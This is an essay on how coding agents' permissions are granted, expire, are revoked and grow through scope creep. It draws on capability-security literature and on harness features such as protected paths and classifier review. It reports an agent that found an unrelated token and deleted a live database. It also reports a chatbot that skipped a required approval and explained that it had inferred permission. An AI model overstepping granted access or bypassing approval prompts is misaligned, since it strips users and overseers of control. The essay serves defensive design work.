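Sudo's timeout is a check on who is at the keyboard, so a password typed for one command also covers a different command a minute later. It also relies on recent activity coming from the user. Suppose an agent makes its 152 edits at a rate of one every 20 seconds, which takes about 51 minutes. An approval that lasted a fixed five minutes would require 11 prompts. If the five minutes restarted with each edit, the agent would need only one prompt, because its own work would keep renewing the approval, and it could work all night with nobody at the keyboard.

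Android ties some permissions to whether the user can see the app. On Android 11 and later, a user can answer a request for the location, microphone or camera with "Only this time". Google's *Request runtime permissions* sets out how long the access then lasts:

- While the app is visible, it has access.
- After the user sends it to the background, it keeps access for a short time.
- If it started a foreground service while visible, it keeps access until that service stops. A foreground service is a task that continues in the background and shows a persistent notification.

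Android also withdraws permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. This has the same effect as changing the permission to "Deny" in the settings, and the user has to grant it again. 9to5Google puts the period at three months or more. Google told The Register (*Google extends right-to-be-forgotten to app permissions on older Android devices*, 2021) that it left "a few months" vague on purpose, so that nobody could use a specific value to game the system.

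An app can count as used even if the user doesn't open it. According to Google's *App hibernation*, tapping one of the app's notifications counts but dismissing it doesn't, and another app can keep it active by connecting to one of its services. A similar rule for agents would have to specify whose use counts. If the agent's own edits counted, the permissions it used most would never expire, even if the user had forgotten granting them.

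Browsers are the closest precedent, because some web applications edit files on the user's computer. Chrome used to end a site's file access when the user closed the site's last tab. Google's *Persistent permissions for the File System Access API* explains that since Chrome 122, a returning user can choose "Allow this time", "Allow on every visit" or "Don't allow". Rahatekar's *New in Chrome 122* gives permission fatigue as the reason for the change.

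The option to allow access on every visit also covers files and folders that the user opens later, although the user still has to open each one. If the user has installed the web application, Chrome makes the access persistent without showing the three choices.

The temporary option has several limits. Chrome automatically ends file access in background tabs by the same logic it uses for one-time permissions to use the camera, microphone or location. Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome* says these expire as soon as any of the following happens:

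- The user closes or leaves the page, or Chrome discards it.
- 16 hours have passed since the user gave permission.
- The user or an employer's policy withdraws it.
- The page has been in the background for five minutes. For a camera or microphone in use, this period starts only when the page stops using it, and Chrome shows an indicator in the meantime.

Unlike sudo's timeout, the 16-hour limit runs regardless of activity. An agent's approval could have a similar pair of limits, one that starts when the agent stops working and a fixed one that its work can't extend.

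Chrome's prompt for returning users also suggests a way to handle Tuesday's edit. The prompt lists all the files and folders the site could previously access, including ones it hasn't requested this time. A harness could likewise show the user Monday's approvals at the start of a new session and offer to restore some of them. The user would have to make one more decision, but the harness wouldn't have to rely on Monday's reasons still applying.

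### What current agents save

According to Anthropic's permission guide for Claude Code, a "don't ask again" answer for a file edit lasts until the session ends, while one for a shell command applies to future sessions anywhere in the repository. The guide is undated but mentions version 2.1.292 of Claude Code. Vendors seldom date their permission guides, so a version number is often the best clue to how current a rule is.

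In Manual mode, Claude Code therefore prompts the user again for Tuesday's edit, but it runs `npm test` without a prompt if the user gave that command lasting approval on Monday. Anthropic says that when the user approves a chain of commands, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five rules. Those parts can then run in other chains if everything else in the chain is also allowed.

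Claude Code requires the prompt to show everything a lasting option would allow. This strengthens premise 1 of the carry-forward argument, because the user has at least seen the rule. It doesn't help with the other two premises, since a user can read `npm test *` without knowing what the tests will do in a month.

According to Snowflake's undated guide, users can give approval once, for the current chat, or always on that machine. For statements in SQL, the language used to query and change databases, an approval covers only the exact statement shown. If the agent changes the target or an argument, Snowflake asks for approval again. This is a strict reading of premise 2, but the same statement can still have different effects at different times. A statement that deletes every row in a table called `drafts` could remove three test entries on Monday and a colleague's work on Tuesday.

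Cortex Code may prompt again for a stored procedure, which is a program kept inside the database, even after the user has chosen "Always allow", because the agent can't always determine what the procedure does. Snowflake handles file edits separately, using patterns that allow most edits automatically but require approval for files such as `.env` and `package.json`. Under the default patterns, Tuesday's edit would probably run without a prompt, whatever the user had answered on Monday.

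Under the settings described in OpenAI's undated guides, Codex can usually edit files in its workspace without asking for approval each time, so there is no individual approval to expire. This access presumably lasts until somebody changes the setting.

GitLab planned to move from session approvals to lasting ones. *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a plan now on pause, would have kept users' rules in a file in their home folder and loaded them at the start of every session. It argues that repeated prompts create friction "without any security benefit" for tools the user has already deliberately decided to trust. That is a fair argument for a harmless search tool, but it is less convincing for an edit, where the user may have trusted one change in one task rather than the tool.

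The plan allows exceptions. A user could permit `npm` commands in general but require a prompt for `npm publish`, which releases a package to other people. However, the file belongs to the user rather than to a project, so a rule written for one repository would also apply in others.

In the forum post *Agent Session Scoped Permissions*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, describes wanting to leave one session unsupervised while watching others. To let the command-line agent edit a folder outside the workspace without further prompts, the user had to add the path to a configuration file that all of the user's agents share, so the permission applied to every session. An approval that lasts only for one session can reduce the need for supervision, because the user could give that session more freedom without giving it to the others. One post can't show how many people want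 session-scoped paths.

### Should edits expire sooner than commands?

The strongest argument for Claude Code's arrangement is that commands recur more predictably than edits. A developer may run the same tests in every session for weeks. If approvals expired at the end of each session, the developer would have to approve the test command 20 times over 20 sessions instead of once.

The files an agent needs to edit depend on the task. Suppose the user approved edits to all 152 files individually on Monday, and Tuesday's bug fix touches 2 of them. Carrying the approvals forward would avoid 2 prompts but leave the agent with permission to edit 150 files that the fix doesn't need. The user also can't tell from a file's path what the new text will be, whereas a command such as `npm test` gives at least some idea of what will happen.

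*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an email, need stricter controls than reversible ones. A user can inspect and undo most edits in a Git repository, but may not be able to undo a command that deletes a database or sends data to someone else. On this reasoning, permission to run such commands should expire before permission to edit source code.

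A familiar command can also do different things at different times. `npm test` runs whatever the project's `package.json` file specifies, usually including test files that the agent may have edited. The approval can last for months while the code behind the command changes every day. A sandbox would limit the damage, but the saved approval does not restrict what the new code does.

In Manual mode, Claude Code already prompts before `find` deletes files, even if a general rule allows `find`, although the user can write a rule for one exact deletion. What an action does seems a better basis for deciding how long its approval lasts than whether the agent uses an edit tool or a shell. Tests that run in a sandbox without network access are good candidates for lasting approval. A command that publishes a package should need new approval each time. An edit approval can reasonably end with the session,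 since renewing it for the two files in Tuesday's fix takes two prompts.

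## Taking a permission back

During the renaming, the user notices that the agent is also rewriting comments and wants to withdraw its permission to edit. The agent has already renamed the folder, edited the 12 files inside it and corrected the imports in 64 other files, for a total of 76 of its 152 edits. If the user waits for the approval to expire, the agent may well make the other 76. The user needs revocation, which means withdrawing a grant so that later actions under it fail.

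Withdrawing the permission could mean several things:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Immediately, so the next edit fails | Later, for example when the agent finishes its turn |
| How much it covers | The whole permission | Part of it, such as edits inside `src/identity` |
| Who loses it | This agent only | Also every helper or script the agent passed it to |
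| How long it lasts | Permanently | Temporarily, while the user reads the changes |

A user who just wants to see what has happened so far might immediately pause all editing by the agent and its helpers. A company that parts ways with an employee would want to revoke the permission permanently, perhaps only for that person.

### Why capabilities seemed irrevocable

A capability names a resource and carries the right to use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) lists the belief that capabilities cannot be taken back as one of three common misconceptions. It quotes an earlier paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, which says that in capability systems "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible".

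The belief starts from two facts that Miller and colleagues accept. Once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, not even whoever created the resource, and the capability alone is enough to get access. Similarly, someone who gives a neighbour a copy of a house key can't make the copy disappear, and the neighbour may have had more copies cut.

Miller and colleagues agree that revocation fails if capabilities work exactly like keys. But in most capability systems that people have built, a capability can refer to a running program as well as to a stored file. The owner of a file can therefore hand out a reference to a go-between and keep the file's own capability. Redell described this method in 1974, and Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, call it the caretaker pattern. In outline:

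```
make_caretaker(target):
    forward(request):
        if target is empty, refuse
        otherwise pass the request to target and return the answer

    revoke():
        set target to empty

    return forward and revoke
```

Suppose `target` is the harness's capability for `login.py`. The harness gives `forward` to the agent and keeps `revoke`. The agent can use `forward` as if it were the file until the harness calls `revoke`. After that, the agent still holds `forward`, but every request through it fails.

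Calling `revoke` also cuts off everyone the agent shared its access with. The agent never had the file's own capability, so it could only have given a helper `forward`, which no longer works for anyone. Small changes to the caretaker produce the other kinds of revocation. If `forward` starts blocking only deletions, the revocation is partial. If `revoke` flips a switch instead of emptying `target`, the harness can restore access later. To cut off one holder without affecting the rest, the harness can make a separate caretaker for each holder.

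Every request now takes an extra step, and a chain of caretakers adds several. Miller and colleagues report that the capability-based operating systems KeyKOS and EROS reduce this overhead by storing where such a chain leads. More recently, *Capstone* (2023), a hardware design, built revocable lending into the capabilities themselves, so a program can hold a capability that overlaps with no other and lend it to an untrusted program. Capstone protects regions of memory, though, so it wouldn't directly help with files.

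### Was anything revoked?

Miller and Shapiro trace the disagreement to two ideas of access. A program's permissions determine what it can do to objects directly, while its authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. When the harness disables a caretaker, the agent keeps its permission to use `forward` but loses its authority over `login.py`. An analysis of permissions alone will find no change, but the agent's next edit will fail, which is what matters to the user.

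That answers the claim that revocation is impossible, but there are practical objections too. Karger and Herbert wanted to give a security officer a list of everyone with access to a compromised file. A list of direct permissions won't include an agent that works through a caretaker. Miller and Shapiro take this as a reason to distrust such lists, which omit anyone who reaches a file through another program. An investigator might still want the list, and would then need the caretaker to record its users.

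Gutmann (2015) is more dismissive in a mailing-list message whose subject line includes the paper's title, *Capability Myths Demolished*. He says that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" all sorts of myths, whether or not the solutions work in practice. People did build KeyKOS and EROS, which partly answers him. But Miller and Shapiro themselves complain that every widely used operating system gives programs far more authority than they need. The caretaker at least doesn't depend on one design. In *Comparing capability systems*, Karp and Miller (2026) discuss several kinds of capability system, and Karp notes that caretakers are an option for all of them.

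A contributor to another mailing-list discussion, *Access control use cases*, argues that people who revoke someone's access rarely want to revoke the access that person gave to others. If a company fires Dave, it usually wants to cut off Dave but not the colleagues who got their access through him. I expect the opposite with an agent. A helper that got its access from the agent is probably working on the same task, so a user who stops one most likely wants to stop both.

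### Membranes

Miller and Shapiro acknowledge that a simple caretaker works only if the target doesn't give out direct access to itself. A similar problem arises with anything the target contains. Suppose the agent has a caretaker for the folder `src/identity` and uses it to request `login.py`. If the folder returns a direct capability for the file, the agent can keep writing to `login.py` after the harness has disabled the folder's caretaker.

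A membrane fixes this by wrapping whatever passes through it. As the programming blog tvcutsem explains, any object that a program gets through a wrapped object is wrapped too. The agent would receive a wrapped `login.py`, and a single switch would cut off its access to both the folder and the file. Nobody has to list the objects in advance, which suits a task where the agent finds files as it goes. Objects the agent passes in are also wrapped, so they can't be used to carry an unwrapped reference back out. Membranes were originally designed for revocation, although Firefox now uses them to keep scripts from different websites apart.

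Revoking a permission doesn't take back plain data the agent has already read. Miller's *From E To ECMAScript And Back Again* gives code for a membrane that returns text and numbers unwrapped. With this membrane, an agent that has read `login.py` still has its text after the membrane is disabled.

According to the blog, a membrane also has to intercept every interaction between the two sides, so they can't share any changeable state. An ordinary file system is that kind of shared state. If the agent can run a shell command under the user's account, it can open `login.py` by its path and bypass the membrane.

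### Access lists and files that are already open

With an access control list, the owner of a file can delete an account's entry, and that account's next attempt to open the file fails. The owner can just as easily revoke part of the permission by changing the entry from "read and write" to "read", or revoke it temporarily by deleting the entry and restoring it later.

The agent usually has no entry of its own on the access list. It runs under the user's account, so deleting that account's entry would also lock out the user. Miller and colleagues know of no access-list system that treats each running program separately. The user could instead create an account just for the agent and delete that account's entry when needed. But if the agent's account had permission to edit the list and had added a helper's account, the helper's entry would remain.

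Deleting an entry also does nothing about a file that the agent already has open. Suppose the agent has its own account and has started a script to correct the imports:

1. The script opens `app/main.py` for writing. Unix checks the list, finds the agent's entry and gives the script a file descriptor, the number that stands for an open file.
2. The user deletes the agent's entry.
3. The script writes through the descriptor. Unix normally checks a file's permissions when a program opens it and not at each write, so the write succeeds.
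4. The script closes the file and tries to open it again. Unix checks the list and refuses.

Miller and Shapiro point out that everyday operating systems give an account permission to open a file, but give a file descriptor to a single process. The user in this example has changed only the account's permission. A script that opens the files one at a time will fail at the next file, but a script that opened all 140 at the start can finish the job. To end that script's access, the user has to stop it and any other process it has sent the descriptors to.

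Unix programs can imitate a caretaker with a pipe, a channel that carries data from one process to another. The script would write into the pipe and a second process would write to the file, so stopping the second process would cut off the script. But Miller and colleagues note that pipes don't support random access, so the script couldn't jump to an import line in the middle of a file.

The agent's calls to the edit tool pass through the harness, so the harness can refuse the next edit, but it can't refuse writes from a script that is already running.

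### What the stopped renaming leaves behind

If the user's revocation takes effect after edit 76, the edit tool can't change the remaining files without a new approval. Several things stay as they were:

- The edits. The folder has its new name and 64 files import it correctly, but the other 76 still use the old name, so the program probably won't run.
- Copies. The agent may have saved the old folder under `/tmp`, and the text of every file it read is still in the conversation. If the model runs on a company's servers, that text has already gone there.
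- Running processes. A script that the agent started earlier can keep editing files.

The project is now in a worse state than if the agent had finished the renaming or never begun. The user could let the agent continue with permission for only the remaining 76 files, correct them by hand, or undo the work.

Undoing the agent's changes requires a record of what the files used to contain, and revoking permission doesn't create one. A user who committed everything to Git before the task can restore that version. Other tools save checkpoints, which are copies of an earlier state, but a checkpoint can only undo the changes it recorded.

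Restoring the files doesn't revoke the agent's permission to edit them. If the user brings back the old imports and leaves the permission in place, the agent may correct them again, so it is safer to revoke first. But restoring a file means writing to it, so an agent that has lost its permission can't undo its own edits, and the user has to run the restore command.

The user should also check what else would disappear. Restoring the whole repository discards the user's own uncommitted work, and Git can't bring back a file it never recorded or retract data the agent has sent elsewhere. Having the agent work in a separate copy of the repository avoids some of these problems, because the user can delete the copy.

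### Telling the model to stop

The quickest response to the rewritten comments would be to type "you no longer have permission to edit files" into the conversation. In Claude Code, such a message influences the model but doesn't withdraw the permission. Anthropic directs users to revoke access through permission rules, permission modes or hooks instead.

The message may still work, because the model will probably comply on its next turn. But the approval remains in force, so if the model misinterprets the message or later follows an instruction in a file to resume editing, the harness will allow the next edit. Another session that relies on the same saved rule won't have received the message. A classifier that reads the conversation might block the edit, but that depends on a second model's judgement.

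Chat instructions are still useful for limits that a file rule can't express, such as "correct the imports but leave the comments alone". The user can rely on them when a lapse by the agent would only be a nuisance, and use an enforced rule when it would do real damage.

### Few proposed systems let users change their minds

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) looked at how often systems let users take a permission back, as part of a survey of systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Between April and early June 2026, they collected 30 candidates by following citations from prominent papers and existing surveys. They dropped 9 that dealt only with standalone language models, applied one policy to every user or described no concrete system. The remaining 21 were 8 peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and 1 open-source system without a paper.

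They read each work in depth and classified it by how users state their permissions, how the system turns these into an internal policy, and how it enforces the policy. The first author did most of the classification, with periodic feedback from the second, and rechecked all the labels at the end.

Only 6 of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them: IronCurtain, AC4A, IsolateGPT, MiniScope, Progent and GAAP. IsolateGPT and MiniScope allow changes only between sessions, so a user who wanted to stop the renaming halfway would have to end the session first. Another two systems update their policies from the user's answers to earlier requests but provide no way to prevent or reverse the updates, so one hasty approval could affect later decisions indefinitely.

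By comparison, 12 of the 21 try to reduce the work of setting permissions, and 12 enforce permissions through fixed code or the user's own decisions rather than a model's judgement. Researchers seem to have worked more on how users grant permissions than on how they withdraw them. The count of six may be a little low, since a paper can leave out a feature of its system.

### Commercial agents, and the folder Cowork kept

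Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, Codex and Claude Cowork. They set up each agent in a clean environment, explored its menus and granted a few permissions, such as access to a test email account or a local folder. They then gave the agent tasks under each available setting. Finally, they revoked the permissions, repeated the tasks to see whether the agent failed, and checked whether the menus showed the change. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permissions to grant or revoke.

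Overall, the commercial agents did better than the academic proposals at letting users update permissions over time. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works on files in folders the user chooses, was an exception. Michael and Roesner found no way in the app to withdraw permission to read or delete files in a folder once the user had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. This contradicted the app's warning about how long the permission would last. As far as they could tell, users could permanently remove the access only by using the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

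Cowork may have changed since. A later revision of the paper cites news articles from September 2026 and keeps the finding, but doesn't report a new test. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* says Cowork needs the user's explicit permission to permanently delete files. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* covers a version of the desktop app for third-party platforms, in which administrators can restrict which folders users attach to a session. Neither control takes back access that a user has already given, so it is unclear whether users can now withdraw folder access in Cowork itself.

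The Claude chatbot had a different problem, because it apparently treated a request in chat as approval. Although the setting for creating email drafts was "Needs approval", it created one without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but they reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no setting that would reliably make the chatbot ask every time.

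These findings come from outside tests of five closed products that change quickly, so they can't show how common such problems are. However, a study of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, cited by Michael and Roesner, also found deceptive or missing options for revoking permissions.

### Removing a rule in Claude Code

Claude Code lets users remove a saved permission rule in the middle of a turn, while the agent is working. According to Anthropic, the change applies from the agent's next tool call. The `/permissions` command lists every rule and the settings file it comes from.

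Before version 2.1.234, Claude Code held the command until the turn finished. At one edit every 20 seconds, the remaining 76 edits would take about 25 minutes. The agent could have made all of them before the change took effect, unless the user stopped the turn.

Removing an allow rule doesn't forbid the action. In Manual mode, Claude Code will prompt the user again. Accept-edits mode itself allows edits in the working directory, so removing the rule might change nothing there. The user would have to switch modes or add a deny rule. Even a deny rule may not be enough if the user has installed a mod, a type of extension that Anthropic says can approve a call despite such a rule in some setups.

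## How permissions grow without a new decision

Scope creep happens when an agent's permissions grow without a new decision by the user. The user may not notice it, whereas a user who removes a rule knows that the permissions have changed. Scope creep has four main causes, and each can start from a permission that made sense when the user gave it.

A permission written as a file pattern can cover files added later. Suppose a user lets an agent edit `config/**` when the folder holds only two files of colour settings. A colleague then adds `config/deploy.yml`, which determines what the company's live servers run. The user hasn't changed the rule, but the agent can now change what those servers run. If the user had listed the two original files instead, the permission wouldn't cover the new one.

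Permission rules also accumulate when nobody removes them. Suppose a user allows edits to `docs/**` in January to correct the manual, to `scripts/**` in February to tidy some tools, and to `deploy/**` in March to fix a release. In April, an agent correcting a spelling mistake can edit the release process. The user approved each rule for one job but never decided that one agent should have all three permissions at once. Permissions that expire when their task ends would avoid this.

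Two permissions can together allow more than either does alone. Suppose the user lets the agent edit `tests/run.sh`, a script that runs the project's tests, and separately lets it run the tests without asking. The agent can then change what the script does and run it, which is close to having permission to run anything. Such combinations become more likely as rules accumulate, because 3 rules form only 3 pairs but 40 rules form 780.

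An agent might also give a helper agent more access than its subtask needs. In the renaming task, the main agent could ask a helper to find the 140 files that import `src/auth`. The helper has to read the repository's 4,000 files, but if it inherits the main agent's permission to edit the repository, it also gets write access it doesn't need.

### Permission and authority

A list of rules doesn't show everything an agent can do. No rule lets the agent delete the user's photographs, but the agent could delete them through the test script. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the photographs are outside the agent's permissions but within its authority. Miller and Shapiro adapted this distinction from Bishop and Snyder.

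In their example, a program named Alice has permission to read the file `/etc/passwd` and a program named Bob doesn't. If Alice may communicate with Bob and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file. Bob's authority therefore depends on what Alice does as well as on the rules.

An agent's authority can grow even when its permissions stay the same. Suppose an agent may edit a project's documentation and run the project's tests. Someone then adds a test that runs the code examples in the documentation to check that they still work. The agent can now write code in the documentation and execute it by running the tests.

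An analyst who looks only at the rules has to assume the worst about every program. Miller and Shapiro explain that this analysis can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Knowing how some programs behave can turn a "maybe" into a "no". For example, if the tests always run in a sandbox that can write only to a temporary folder, an edited test script can't delete the photographs.

Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission or least authority. They show how much the two can differ with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names, so `cp` must be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no access to anything else. The authority a job requires therefore depends partly on how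 programs receive their files.

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI agent was working in a test environment on 24 April 2026 when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It searched unrelated files, found a token (a string that a program presents to prove its rights) and used it to delete the company's live database. The founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains.

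In fact the token gave access to everything in the account. Giving the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway recovered the data and has since made such deletions reversible for 48 hours. The token's rights hadn't grown, since they had been too broad from the start. But because a file held the token, an agent's permission to read that file also let it delete a database.

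### Can a right ever leak?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general procedure can determine in advance, for every system, whether a permission could ever spread.

Their model is a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell contains the rights that the subject has to the object. Subjects change the table through commands, which check that certain rights are present and then carry out a fixed series of steps. Each step adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, this command lets a file's owner give a friend permission to read it:

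```
command confer_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

A right leaks when a command puts it into a cell that didn't already contain it. Harrison and colleagues stress that leaks aren't necessarily bad, since sharing a file with a friend counts as one. Before giving the friend a right, the owner would want to know whether it could spread further. They suggest removing the owner from the table, along with anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on, and then checking whether any sequence of commands by the remaining subjects could leak the right.

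The proof constructs a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell, which keeps them in order.
2. A subject's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell. If the machine is at that cell, they also record the machine's current state.
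3. Each command carries out one move of the machine. When the machine reaches a new part of the tape, the command creates another subject.
4. One right represents the machine's final state, so it leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. A procedure that could determine, for every protection system, whether a right leaks could also be used to do this, so no such procedure can exist.

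The result assumes that a system may have any commands of this form and can keep creating subjects without limit. If no command can create anything, the question can always be answered, though doing so may take impractically long. Harrison and colleagues also gave a procedure for systems in which every command has only one step, but they admit that such systems aren't very realistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps.

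Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that the proof for one-step systems wrongly ignored commands that delete rights. They corrected the proof, and the main result about systems in general still holds. They also questioned the definition of a leak. If a user withdraws an agent's right to edit a file and later restores it, the original definition counts this as a leak because the agent lacked the right just beforehand. Tripunitara and Li think it makes more sense to ask whether a right appears somewhere it didn't exist at the start. They show that no general procedure can determine this either.

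It is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Miller and Shapiro say the result shows how easy it is to design rules that defy analysis, but that people often misread it as ruling out such proofs. They count at least three systems for which the question is decidable. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* mentions a system, presented by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976, for which the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the system's size.

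If nothing an agent does can add a rule to its harness, no sequence of its actions can give it a permission that the rules don't already contain. This requires preventing the agent from editing the rules themselves. Even then, the agent can gain authority without adding a rule, for example by editing a test script and running it.

### Files that hold the rules

A harness usually keeps its permission rules in ordinary files. Claude Code stores some of them in `.claude/settings.json` inside the project. Taken literally, permission to edit everything in the project would include permission to edit that file, and the agent could then give itself any right the harness controls. Other files that configure the harness, such as those that set up hooks or connect outside tools, pose a similar problem. A write grant therefore has to exclude all of these files, even if its pattern matches them.

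Anthropic calls the excluded locations protected paths. Claude Code checks for them before the allow rules in settings files, so a rule such as `Edit(.claude/**)` doesn't approve a write to `.claude` in advance. In Manual and accept-edits modes, Claude Code asks the user. In auto mode, it sends the proposed write to the classifier. It refuses the write in a mode for locked-down scripts and allows it in the mode that bypasses permission checks, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments.

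Besides Claude Code's own settings, the protected paths include `.git`, shell start-up files such as `.bashrc`, and the configuration of several editors and build tools. Other programs read many of these files automatically, and some run commands from them, so an edit could take effect later and outside the harness. Protecting these files reduces the risk that permission to write will also let the agent run commands through another program.

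When Claude Code asks for permission to write to `.claude`, one option lets the agent edit its own settings for the rest of the session. A user who chooses it has made a new decision, so the expanded permissions aren't strictly scope creep. But the changed settings can remain after the approval expires.

A standard list can't include every file that matters in a particular project. The `config/deploy.yml` file from the earlier example isn't on it, so a user who wants a prompt before each change to that file has to write an ask rule.

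### Rules nearly as broad as a shell

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that allows shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python and Node, which run whatever script they receive. An interpreter rule can be nearly as broad as full shell access, because a script can change files and start other programs.

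Anthropic doesn't say whether the 43 percent is a share of all active users or only of those with a rule. If the 43 and 5 percent are both shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. If both are shares of users with a rule, just under half had. Anthropic says "that share", apparently the 49.5 percent, was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. It also reports that 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

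These figures come from an announcement that argues for auto mode, and outsiders can't easily check them. They also count rules that users wrote deliberately, so they measure how common broad permissions are, not how much permissions have grown without a new decision. Still, a broad rule leaves more room for that growth. A user who allows all Python commands to run one script has also allowed every script that anyone, including the agent, adds later.

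When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. These include rules for all shell commands, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules that let the agent use package managers' run commands or start helpers. Claude Code does this because it applies allow rules before it consults the classifier, so a command that matches a rule runs without review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the broad rules stayed active, the commands most capable of causing damage would bypass the classifier.

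Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` stay in effect because they cover a specific command, and sending it to the classifier every time would slow routine work. A narrow rule can still be part of a harmful combination, as with the test script. Anthropic also says its list of broad rules is a best effort and will inevitably be incomplete.

Claude Code leaves the settings files unchanged and restores the broad rules when the user switches to another mode. A user who returns to Manual mode to supervise the agent more closely therefore also brings back an old rule that lets all Python commands run without a prompt. The user has to remove that rule to see prompts for those commands.

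### What helpers inherit

A helper agent gets its instructions from the main agent, which may have interpreted the user's request too broadly. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in Git). The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. If a main agent had passed this request to a helper as "delete the old remote branches", the helper would have seen no sign that the original request was ambiguous.

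In auto mode, the classifier checks a task before the helper starts it. Anthropic says this check must come first because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the helper's session, so the task looks fully authorised. While the helper works, Claude Code applies the same rules to it as to the main session. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews everything the helper did. If it finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

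These checks screen for unauthorised or dangerous work, but they don't limit the helper's permissions to what its subtask needs. Auto mode allows most edits in the working directory without a classifier check, so a helper that only needs to find the importing files could also change them. Read-only access would prevent this without making the search harder.

Agents can also affect each other without one delegating to another. Suppose one agent may edit a project's release notes, and a second reads those notes and may publish the software. Each set of permissions looks reasonable, but the first agent's text could influence what the second publishes. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes finding such links before the agents run. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages.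 Parisel assumes that messages can carry influence both ways, since even a helper's answer might contain an instruction for the agent that started it.

To pick out the most serious links, Parisel scores each pair of resources by how far apart they are in the organisation's hierarchy. Two resources that share only the top level score 1/2. Two in the same department, one level down, score 1/8, and the score falls by a factor of four with each further level. Parisel then multiplies the score by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. For a link through shared files, each pair consists of something the first agent can write and something the second can read, and the link counts if the highest-scoring pair reaches a threshold set by the organisation. With a threshold of 0.2, every link between departments counts, but a link within a department counts only if its sensitivity factor is at least 1.6.

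Parisel then adds up what an agent could affect, including the permitted actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. The total is deliberately a worst case, because an arrow shows only that influence is possible. Parisel demonstrates the method on an illustrative organisation rather than working agents, so the paper doesn't measure how often such links cause harm.

### Growth that users want

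Users choose patterns partly because they want permissions to grow somewhat. A user who allows `src/**` usually wants the rule to cover files that don't exist yet. If the agent adds 30 source files during a task, a fixed list of files would cause at least 30 extra prompts, and the user would probably approve every one. Harrison and colleagues make the related point that any interesting system needs commands that can pass on some rights.

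Growth isn't creep if the user's original decision already included it. One way to tell is to ask whether someone who read the rule at the time could have foreseen the kind of effect it now allows, even without foreseeing the particular file:

| Cause | Growth the user probably accepted | Scope creep |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern matches new files | `src/**` covers a new source file | `config/**` covers a file that controls live servers |
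| Rules pile up | Permission to run the tests carries over to the next task | Permission to edit `deploy/**` outlasts the release it was for |
| Permissions combine | The agent edits a test and runs it in a sandbox | The agent edits a test script and runs it with the user's full access |
| A helper inherits permissions | A helper that searches the repository can read it | The same helper can edit it |

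A harness has no record of what the user foresaw, but it could look for signs that a rule now allows a different kind of effect. For example, when a new file matches an old pattern, the harness could prompt the user only if the file controls deployment or contains commands that another program runs automatically. If only one of the 30 new files met either condition, the user would see one prompt instead of 30. The harness could also show that `config/**` covered 2 files when the user accepted the rule and covers 19 now.

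Who causes a permission to grow also matters. An agent that creates a source file in a folder it can already edit gains little authority. But if it changes the build settings so that another program runs everything in that folder, it extends its own authority. The user should have to approve that change, even if a rule already allows the edit.

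## Renamed, linked and replaced files

Suppose a user approves edits to `src/auth/login.py`, and the agent later renames the folder, so the same code is now at `src/identity/login.py`. Whether the approval still covers it depends on whether the harness recorded the path shown in the prompt or the stored file that the path led to at the time. The path and the file can stop matching even if nobody changes a permission rule, because ordinary programs constantly rename, link and replace files.

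### Names and stored files

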